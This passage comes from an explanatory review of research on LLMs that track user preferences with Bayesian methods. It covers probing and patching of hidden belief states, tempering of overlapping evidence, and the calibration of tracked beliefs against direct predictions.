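The obvious reason is the tracker's all-or-nothing likelihood, which permanently rules out any preferences that conflict with a user's choice, even if that choice was a mistake. A neural network trained on the tracker's recommendations only approximates this rule. An odd choice probably shifts the network's estimate without completely ruling out any preferences, which helps when users are inconsistent but is a flaw if their choices always match their preferences.

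For a more realistic test, the researchers recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their preferences for the four features and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The researchers told them to choose in line with their ratings, but on average only 60% of choices matched the flight that the ratings implied. Some mismatches were probably due to carelessness. Others may reflect preferences that four ratings can't express, such as not caring about price below a certain amount.

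If each choice independently has a 60% chance of fitting the ratings, the first four all fit only 13% of the time, so the tracker would usually have eliminated the person's stated preferences before the fifth round. The Bayesian-trained LLMs were again more accurate than the tracker, and more accurate than the oracle-trained LLMs.

The comparison with untrained LLMs is less impressive. Most people wanted cheaper flights, so an untrained LLM could do well by assuming this about everyone. The untrained Gemma scored about 60% on simulated users with the preferences people had reported, compared with 37% on the full set of simulated users. With real people, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve, and the Bayesian-trained models overtook them in only some model families.

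Bayesian teaching also seems to have erased some of Gemma's knowledge of travellers. In one version of the test, the model saw people's actual choices and then predicted which new flights they would pick if they followed their ratings. Before seeing any choices, the untrained Gemma was the most accurate. It got worse as it saw more choices, while the Bayesian-trained Gemma improved and ended up the most accurate. A teacher with a uniform prior trains the LLM to treat a preference for expensive flights as just as likely as a preference for cheap ones. Giving the teacher a realistic prior might avoid this loss.

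Qiu and colleagues compared the LLMs with only one symbolic model, whose likelihood allows no mistakes, so their experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that LLMs are more robust to noise than symbolic models. A softer likelihood could give a person's favourite flight a 60% chance of being chosen and each of the other two 20%. A choice that doesn't fit a candidate would then cut that candidate's odds to a third of what a fitting choice would have given, instead of to zero.

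For the simulated users, a softened tracker would close the gap if it were given the error rate. A program that has the correct prior and likelihood and recommends the most probable choice does at least as well on average as any other predictor, including the LLM trained to imitate it. The update would take no longer, since the program would compute the same utilities. This guarantee doesn't extend to real people, because nobody knows the correct likelihood for them. A softened tracker with a realistic prior would still be a much fairer comparison, and the trained LLM might beat it by picking up on preferences that four weights can't represent.

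Li and colleagues' film experiment does use a softened tracker as the teacher. The user compares pairs of films, and the tracker gives the answer "I prefer film i to film j" a probability of:

P(yes) = σ((u(i) − u(j)) / 0.1)

Here u is a film's utility and σ is the logistic function, so this is the softmax likelihood from earlier with a sharpness of 10. The simulated users in that experiment never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether softening helps with users who do. On 6% of turns, softening led the tracker to repeat a question the user had already answered, because it never treated an answer as certain.

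### Writing the belief into the training data

Li and colleagues also compared two kinds of training target. In one, the LLM learned only the teacher's actions, which were its questions and final answer. In the other, it also learned to write out the teacher's belief before each action. For films, the LLM wrote the average weight on each of eight attributes, and before the final recommendation it also listed the utility of each candidate film.

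The table covers two of the teachers tested. Both asked the question with the highest expected information gain, but one used exact or nearly exact inference and the other used an approximation that takes less compute. Success means finding the user's favourite among 40 unseen films after ten questions, or recovering the whole circuit after 18.

| Puzzle | Teacher | Teacher's success | LLM trained on actions | LLM trained on beliefs and actions |
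|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Approximate | 41% | 9% | 35% |
| Films | Nearly exact | 56% | 8% | 41% |
| Circuits | Approximate | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| Circuits | Exact | 100% | 64% | 84% |

Writing the belief down made a very large difference for films. The model trained on actions alone asked fairly good questions but couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. Its success hardly changed when the researchers gave it the teacher's questions and answers instead of its own, but rose to a large fraction of the teacher's when they kept its own questions and let a Bayesian program make the final recommendation.

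Untrained Gemma had the same weakness when given the tracker's belief. Training can apparently fix it, since the model that learned to write out utilities almost always recommended the film with the highest utility on its list.

Actions alone were enough to train Qiu and colleagues' flight models, perhaps because the decision was easier to learn. Each of their training dialogues had five recommendations, each chosen from three flights, whereas each dialogue for the film model had one recommendation, chosen from 40 films. On circuits, training on actions alone was nearly enough with the approximate teacher, because the answers to the questions are parts of the solution.

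A more exact teacher helped on films, but on circuits it produced the weaker model, even though both teachers solved every puzzle. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher's way of choosing between equally good questions made its behaviour harder to predict, which would fit the explanation above for why oracle labels are hard to learn from. They trained each model only once, though, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

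Written beliefs also make mistakes easier to trace. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes down its belief about the other party before acting. A fixed rule computes an action from this belief, and a program compares it with what the model did. On 181 turns where this comparison was possible, it distinguished wrong beliefs from actions that were inconsistent with the model's own belief. A written belief may still differ from whatever the network uses internally, and a model trained only on recommendations writes no belief to check.

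### Looking for a belief inside the network

In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' trained models, mainly Gemma. They wanted to know whether the Bayesian-trained version contains something like the tracker's belief or produces similar recommendations in another way.

In the fifth round, the Bayesian-trained Gemma made the same recommendation as the tracker 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained one did so 69% of the time. Because the tracker is itself right about 81% of the time, these agreement rates aren't comparable with the accuracy figures above. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed, it usually favoured the tracker's second choice. On average it gave that flight a probability of 52% and the tracker's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model.

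To look inside, the researchers used linear probes. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a particular quantity from that list:

q = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and q is the probe's estimate of the belief about one feature. W and b are fitted on example dialogues to bring q close to the tracker's probabilities for the five possible weights on that feature. If the probe succeeds on new dialogues, the hidden state contains information about the tracker's belief in a form that is easy to extract.

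Each probe is scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its estimate and the tracker's belief, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Assigning equal probability to all five weights gives an average divergence of about 0.66 after four choices. The best probe of the oracle-trained Gemma reached 0.40, and the best probe of the Bayesian-trained one reached 0.25. Probes of the untrained Gemma did little better than assigning equal probabilities. The belief first becomes readable between layers 15 and 25 of the model's 42.

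The untrained Gemma is an important control because a probe fitted to the tracker's beliefs might do some of the inference itself, by combining raw facts about past choices that any LLM would store. Such a probe should also have worked on the untrained model, which had read the same dialogues, so fine-tuning must have added most of what the probes found.

### Changing the belief

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. To test whether the model uses its belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied a method called patching, in which they changed the hidden states and checked whether the recommendations changed.

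Suppose they want the model to believe that the user likes short flights. They take the 500 training dialogues in which the tracker was most confident of this and average the model's hidden states in each layer. They then blend the average, v, into the hidden states of a new dialogue:

h′ = 0.5 × h + 0.5 × v

They do this in eight layers, for the word that reports the user's fourth choice and the next 32 words or word pieces. They also give the tracker the same new belief and see what it recommends. If the model uses its belief as the tracker does, it should switch flights when the tracker switches and otherwise keep its recommendation.

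The tracker switched in roughly a third of the dialogues. To stop a model from scoring well by never switching, the researchers averaged its accuracy on dialogues where it should switch with its accuracy on those where it shouldn't, which gives such a model 50%. The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 77% and the oracle-trained one 52%, or 54% in the results by feature. Blending in random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the switches.

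Patching had the strongest effect in about the layers where the belief first becomes readable. It had no effect in the upper layers, although probes could still read the belief there. Patching a single layer or only a few words had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to spread its belief over many positions.

When the researchers patched the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the oracle-trained model, its score rose from 52% to 61%. Patching the oracle-trained model's beliefs into the Bayesian-trained model lowered its score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs help the oracle-trained model, but it still makes less use of them than the Bayesian-trained model does.

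This comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle-trained model, because the researchers chose the layers, number of words and blending strength that worked best on the Bayesian-trained one. The oracle-trained model might respond more to a patch tuned for it. The averaged hidden states also contain whatever else the 500 dialogues have in common. Users who like short flights have usually just chosen several short flights, so the patch may partly insert information about choices the current user didn't make, along with a conclusion about the user's preferences.

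Another experiment suggests that the model relies mainly on looking back over the whole history of choices, rather than updating its belief after each round. The tracker can revise its belief after each choice or multiply all the likelihoods at the end, with the same result. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections between words in the Bayesian-trained Gemma, so that information could flow in only one of these two ways. Agreement with the tracker fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only consult all the past choices at the end, and to 56% when each round could draw only on the one before. Blocking the same number of connections at random reduced agreement to 38% or less.

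### Decoded beliefs and an outside rule

The last test separates the quality of the model's belief from how well the model uses it. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read the belief from the model's hidden states, calculated the average weights and applied the Bayesian Assistant's rule. This repeats the belief-based prediction, which earlier took beliefs from the model's answers to questions. The figures are rates of agreement with the tracker.

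| Model | Training | Model's own recommendation | Decoded belief with outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Bayesian | 84% | 86% |
| | Oracle | 69% | 78% |
| Llama | Bayesian | 83% | 86% |
| | Oracle | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen | Bayesian | 73% | 80% |
| | Oracle | 68% | 74% |

The outside rule adds only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained Gemma, so the model already uses nearly everything the probe can find. The rule adds 9 points for the oracle-trained Gemma, whose belief is better than its recommendations suggest. The two models' own recommendations differ by 15 points, and about 8 points of that difference remain when the same rule acts on both beliefs. So roughly half of the benefit of Bayesian teaching comes from better beliefs and half from better use of them.

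Qwen's results are the most puzzling. When Qiu and colleagues asked the Bayesian-trained Qwen for the user's preferences, its answers led to recommendations barely better than chance. But a probe of the same model recovered beliefs that led to the tracker's recommendation 80% of the time. Qwen evidently encodes information about the user that it can't state when asked, so an LLM's stated beliefs can badly understate what it has inferred. Yet patching Qwen's belief had almost no effect on its recommendations. Qwen may compute them without using the patched belief, or the patch may not have suited its architecture.

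These experiments show that the Bayesian-trained Gemma contains an approximation of the tracker's belief, and that changing this approximation usually changes the recommendation in the right direction. That makes it hard to argue that the model has merely memorised good answers. The experiments don't show how the network combines a belief with three flights to pick one, because the outside rule reproduces only the result of that step. The probes also read one feature at a time, so they can't show whether the model keeps track of which preferences go together.

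All of this evidence comes from the flight task, but the case for training an LLM depends on what it can do in other tasks. The Bayesian-trained Gemma might use the same internal belief about price when it recommends a hotel, or it might have learned a looser habit, such as favouring options that resemble earlier choices. Patching could help distinguish these possibilities. If patching in a belief about price from flight dialogues changed the model's hotel recommendations as the tracker predicts, the model would have learned a representation of the user that works for more than one task.

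## Calibration of tracked beliefs and direct predictions

Most of the results so far concern accuracy, not calibration. Even when a belief tracker applies Bayes' rule exactly, its probabilities are calibrated only if its prior and likelihood are right.

### When Bayes' rule gives calibrated probabilities

In the first section's example, the tracker started with a 50% probability that the user cares about price, 25% for duration and 25% for stops. It assumed that people pick their favourite of three flights 80% of the time. After the user picked flight E, the tracker raised the probability for duration to 73%.

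The table shows how many of 2,000 users would pick E if all the tracker's assumptions were right, and how many would if one assumption were wrong. The tracker predicts 73% in every row.

| What the users are really like | Price users who pick E | Duration users who pick E | Stops users who pick E | Share who care about duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the tracker assumes | 100 | 400 | 50 | 73% |
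| 80% care about price, 10% about duration, 10% about stops | 160 | 160 | 20 | 47% |
| They pick their favourite 50% of the time, the others 25% each | 250 | 250 | 125 | 40% |

The second row describes an error in the prior. Such errors usually fade as the user makes more choices, but slowly if the prior is too narrow. Suppose each choice is three times as likely from someone who cares about duration as from someone who cares about price. A tracker that starts with 75% on price needs two such choices before duration becomes more likely, while one that starts with 99% needs five. Arcanjo and colleagues saw this slow learning with an LLM's stated ranges, which they had to widen about 16-fold.

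The third row describes an error in the likelihood, which does not fade in the same way. Suppose a user chooses between a short and a long flight on every trip, and people pick the kind they prefer 60% of the time. A tracker that assumes 90% has too sharp a likelihood. After a single choice of a short flight, it gives 90% to "prefers short flights", when the correct probability is 60%. Both figures are the same after 21 choices that split 11 to 10 in favour of short flights. Accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, because a tracker with the correct likelihood would favour the same kind of flight.

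### Evidence counted twice

A tracker can also have the right likelihood for each piece of evidence and still be overconfident if the pieces overlap.

Suppose the tracker gives 50% to "prefers short flights", and the user makes a choice that is three times as likely with that preference as without it. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability rises to 75%. The user then mentions having taken the quick flight, and an LLM treats the remark as new evidence with the same likelihood ratio. The odds become 9:1 and the probability 90%. The probability should have stayed at 75%, because the remark only repeated a choice that the tracker had already counted.

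The usual repair is to raise each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

P(θ | evidence) ∝ P(θ) × P(evidence₁ | θ)^α × P(evidence₂ | θ)^α

With α = ½, each ratio of 3 becomes √3, or about 1.73. The two multiply to 3, and the probability is 75% again.

The right exponent depends on how much the evidence overlaps. If the choice and the remark had been independent, 90% would have been correct and tempering would have made the tracker underconfident. If they overlap as before and the user makes another, independent choice with a ratio of 3, the correct probability is 90%, but the untempered tracker gives 96% and the one with α = ½ gives 84%. An exponent of two thirds would give 90%, but a developer can't know that without data on how the evidence overlaps.

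Tempering has no effect on the Bayesian Assistant's all-or-nothing likelihood, because any positive power of 0 is 0 and any power of 1 is 1. It is most useful when an LLM supplies the likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues, whose hypotheses are rules written in words, temper their weights for a different reason, to stop one hypothesis from dominating early. They gradually remove the tempering during training, so by the end nothing corrects for overlapping evidence.

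### BIRD

An early system that moved the probability calculation out of the LLM faces the same problem. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, studied decisions such as whether to build a charging station at a particular site. An LLM lists the relevant factors, such as accessibility, and rates the outcome from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for 128 random combinations of factor values. A program fits a probability to each factor value so that the combined results match these ratings. When a new site comes up, the LLM identifies which factor values its description implies, and the program combines their probabilities:

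P(build) = Π pⱼ / (Π pⱼ + Π (1 − pⱼ))

Two factors that each give 75% combine to 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90%. That is right if the factors are independent, but not if they overlap, as "beside a busy road" and "heavy traffic" do. The general formula gives each factor a weight, which works like the exponent above, but Feng and colleagues set every weight to 1. Fitting the probabilities to the LLM's ratings of whole combinations may compensate for some of the overlap.

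One test of BIRD used 350 pairs of conditions for which people had judged which condition better supported an outcome, or whether both supported it equally. BIRD's probabilities matched these judgments with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.59. GPT-4 scored 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from guessing, when it reasoned step by step and stated a probability for each condition separately. It scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to compare them.

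This test measures ranking rather than calibration, because a system that exaggerated all of BIRD's probabilities but kept their order would score just as well.

### Explicit updating in event forecasting

The best direct comparison of Bayes' rule with an LLM's own updating uses forecasts of events rather than user preferences. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that searches the web to answer yes-or-no questions about the future. After each search, the LLM rewrites a short record containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The new probability does not have to follow Bayes' rule.

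Murphy then replaced the LLM's probabilities with an explicit update on the same search results. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical they would be if it weren't. A program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio:

ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4, which would move a probability of 50% to 77%. Raising the ratio to the power 0.35 reduces the move, so the probability reaches only 61%. Murphy had also tried asking for the ratio directly, but the answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

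The table covers 80 questions. The Brier Index is based on the squared error of the probabilities. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better.

| Method | Best exponent | Brier Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM rewrites its own belief | none | 70.4 | 0.083 |
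| Starting probability, no updating | none | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Explicit update, each search result judged alone | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| Explicit update, LLM also sees the query and the written evidence | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| As above, with results summarised and earlier summaries included | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |

The explicit update did worse on both measures, even though Murphy chose the exponents that worked best on these same 80 questions. The best exponent was 0.05, which almost ignores the ratings, and it was 0 when the LLM saw all the earlier search results in full. Overlap between web pages can explain some of this, but exponents this low suggest that the ratings were poor.

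The result is a reason for caution about preference trackers such as HyperTrace that rely on an LLM to score evidence. It applies less to trackers that compute the likelihood of a choice from prices and durations, because no LLM has to judge how typical a web page is.

Writing the belief down in a structured record helped some models. On 400 questions, the record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with the same agent without it. GPT-5.4 showed no clear effect.

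### BayesBench

In June 2026, researchers released BayesBench, a set of simulations that compare LLMs' beliefs with a Bayesian reference as evidence arrives over a conversation. They tested seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much less capable than the best current models.

In the simplest task, estimating a coin's bias from a series of flips, larger models moved their estimates further towards the extremes than the evidence justified. An exact tracker would give the same answer however the flips were divided between messages, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen did not. Its estimates were 26 percentage points from the exact answer on average when each message contained one flip, 15 points when each contained ten, and 18 points when all 100 flips came at once.

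The task closest to preference tracking uses film ratings. The researchers sorted users of the MovieLens website into four types:

- fans of dark and gritty films (12% of users)
- fans of family and feel-good films (18%)
- fans of mainstream blockbusters (28%)
- fans of arthouse films and classics (42%)

The researchers first subtract each person's average rating so that the types reflect taste rather than generosity. The LLM's prompt lists how common each type is and its average rating for each of 50 films, with titles and genres replaced by labels such as "Item 14". The LLM then sees a new user's ratings of those films one at a time. As it sees them, the researchers measure the probabilities it gives to the four types and to the five possible star ratings of another film.

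The table shows the average total variation distance between the LLM's probabilities and the exact ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, where 0 means the probabilities are identical and 100 means they have no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
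| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

None of the models follows the reference closely. Small models update their beliefs about the user's type too little. Larger models assign more probability to the true type as ratings accumulate, but still less than the reference does.

For the next rating, the pattern reverses, and larger models are further from the exact probabilities. Overconfidence probably explains part of this. If the exact probability of four stars is 45%, a model that is certain of four stars has a distance of 55 even though its best guess is right. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the exact calculation needs each type's ratings of the film in question, which the prompt leaves out so that the model can't look up the answer.

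The researchers then repeated the rating question, adding a sentence that named the user type the LLM considered most likely. This reduced the error in stars for some models, but the gains were modest and uneven. Averaging the LLM's predictions over all four types, weighted by its beliefs, gave almost the same results. In both versions the LLM still had to work out how a user of a given type would rate the film, whereas in belief-based prediction an outside rule would do this.

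The remaining tasks add a simulated person who describes the evidence in a particular style. In one, the LLM talks to someone who may have behaved badly in a real dispute posted on Reddit. The models assigned a lower probability to the person being at fault when the person told the story in conversation than when the same facts were given as plain text. In larger models, this bias shrank as the person revealed more of the story.

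In the other, simulated patients exaggerate their symptoms, play them down, insist on their own diagnosis or report them accurately. Midway through the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, while the smallest stayed much closer to guessing. Again, telling a model which style it had inferred helped only some models. Even with accurate patients, the models raised "urgent" cases to "emergency" 54% to 95% of the time.

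### When a wrong probability changes the decision

A miscalibrated belief does no harm if it leads to the same action as the correct one. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues measure the harm by dividing the loss from a bad decision into two parts.

Suppose the loss is 7 for buying a ticket the user doesn't want and 3 for failing to buy one they do want. The assistant should then buy only if the probability that the user wants the ticket is above 70%. If the true probability is 60%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for buying and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for not buying. An LLM that states 75% and buys has an excess loss of 1.0 because its belief is wrong. An LLM that states 60% and buys has the same excess loss because it doesn't act on its belief correctly. If the true probability is 90%, an LLM that states 75% and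 buys has no excess loss, since buying is still the better choice.

Sun and colleagues gave current models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case, then separately for a decision under nine sets of costs. With at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. With five features, these models made errors, mainly in their beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often failed to act on its beliefs even in the simple cases. When the researchers gave it the probability, it still made the wrong decision more than 10% of the time.

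They also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on three tasks: tables like these, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's beliefs much more than its decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but barely changed its beliefs. Mixing the two kinds of training improved both, whether the model gave its belief and its decision in one conversation or in two. Qiu and colleagues had found something similar in a flight task, where training on both the tracker's recommendations and its estimated preferences worked best.

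These experiments don't involve user preferences, but they suggest that a developer who wants both good probabilities and good actions from an LLM should train for both.

### Which studies measured calibration

To draw a reliability curve, researchers group predictions by confidence and plot the share that came true in each group. Expected calibration error summarises the curve in one number:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group g) × |share correct in g − average confidence in g|

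Suppose half of a program's predictions have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but its calibration error is 0.10.

A method can have a low calibration error and still be poor at telling successes from failures, according to *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a study of how well AI agents predict their own success. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that, across four LLMs and three catalogues, average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. The same model could therefore be overconfident about toys and underconfident about items in another catalogue. That study tested whether the items existed, not whether the user would like them.

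A poor log-loss usually doesn't show whether the predictions were miscalibrated or just uninformative. The exception is a log-loss well above that of giving every option the same probability, because a calibrated predictor's expected log-loss can't exceed that limit. Direct prediction scored far above the limit on Arcanjo and colleagues' electric car data, so it must have been badly miscalibrated there. On the Chinese car data, direct prediction and Agentic-Priors both exceeded the limit, but the gap for Agentic-Priors was small enough to be due to chance.

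A model can be well calibrated and still be far from a Bayesian reference. In the film task, a program that ignored all the ratings and always gave the four types 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% would be calibrated if new users came in those proportions, but far from the exact posterior. The distance also depends on the choice of reference. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Qiu and colleagues' trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian Assistant did, so they compared the models with a sharper version of it. The Bayesian-trained Gemma's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-trained Gemma. But the simulated users in that task never make mistakes, so a model that puts more probability on its choice than the reference does could still be well calibrated.

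The table shows how each study assessed probabilities in its main results.

| Study | What it predicted | Measure of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arcanjo and colleagues | Real people's choices | Log-loss |
| Shen and colleagues (HyperTrace) | Choices between chatbot replies | None |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Simulated users' flights | Distance from the Bayesian Assistant |
| BayesBench | Film ratings and user types | Distance from the exact probabilities |
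| Sun and colleagues | Outcomes with known probabilities | Squared distance from the true probability |
| Murphy | World events | Calibration error and Brier Index |

Calibration error is a common measure in neighbouring fields. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses it for reward models, which predict which of two LLM replies people prefer. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) applies it to estimated choice probabilities, but with simulated users and no LLM.

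*BALAR* (2026) measures the calibration of an explicit belief tracker built around an LLM, but on reasoning problems, including medical cases, rather than preferences. Larger models generally had lower calibration error. The study also corrects the final probabilities by temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens them by an amount fitted on other cases. A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75%, as the exponent of one half did. But it flattens the prior as well, so a well-founded 90% from earlier users' data would also fall to 75% before the new user had made any choice. On the medical cases, the LLM's final answer was more accurate than the tracker's most probable one, so the tracker's belief lacked some information that the LLM could use. *BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also reports better calibration on reasoning tasks after applying numerical Bayesian inference to an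 LLM's outputs.

None of the preference-tracking studies in the table reports a reliability curve or calibration error that compares an explicit tracker with direct prediction on real people's choices. This comparison might not require a new experiment, because Arcanjo and colleagues' tracker and direct predictor both gave probabilities for the same held-out choices at every stage from cold start onwards. Plotting separate reliability curves for each stage would also help locate the source of any error. A poor prior should matter less as choices accumulate, while an overly sharp likelihood would keep causing overconfidence.
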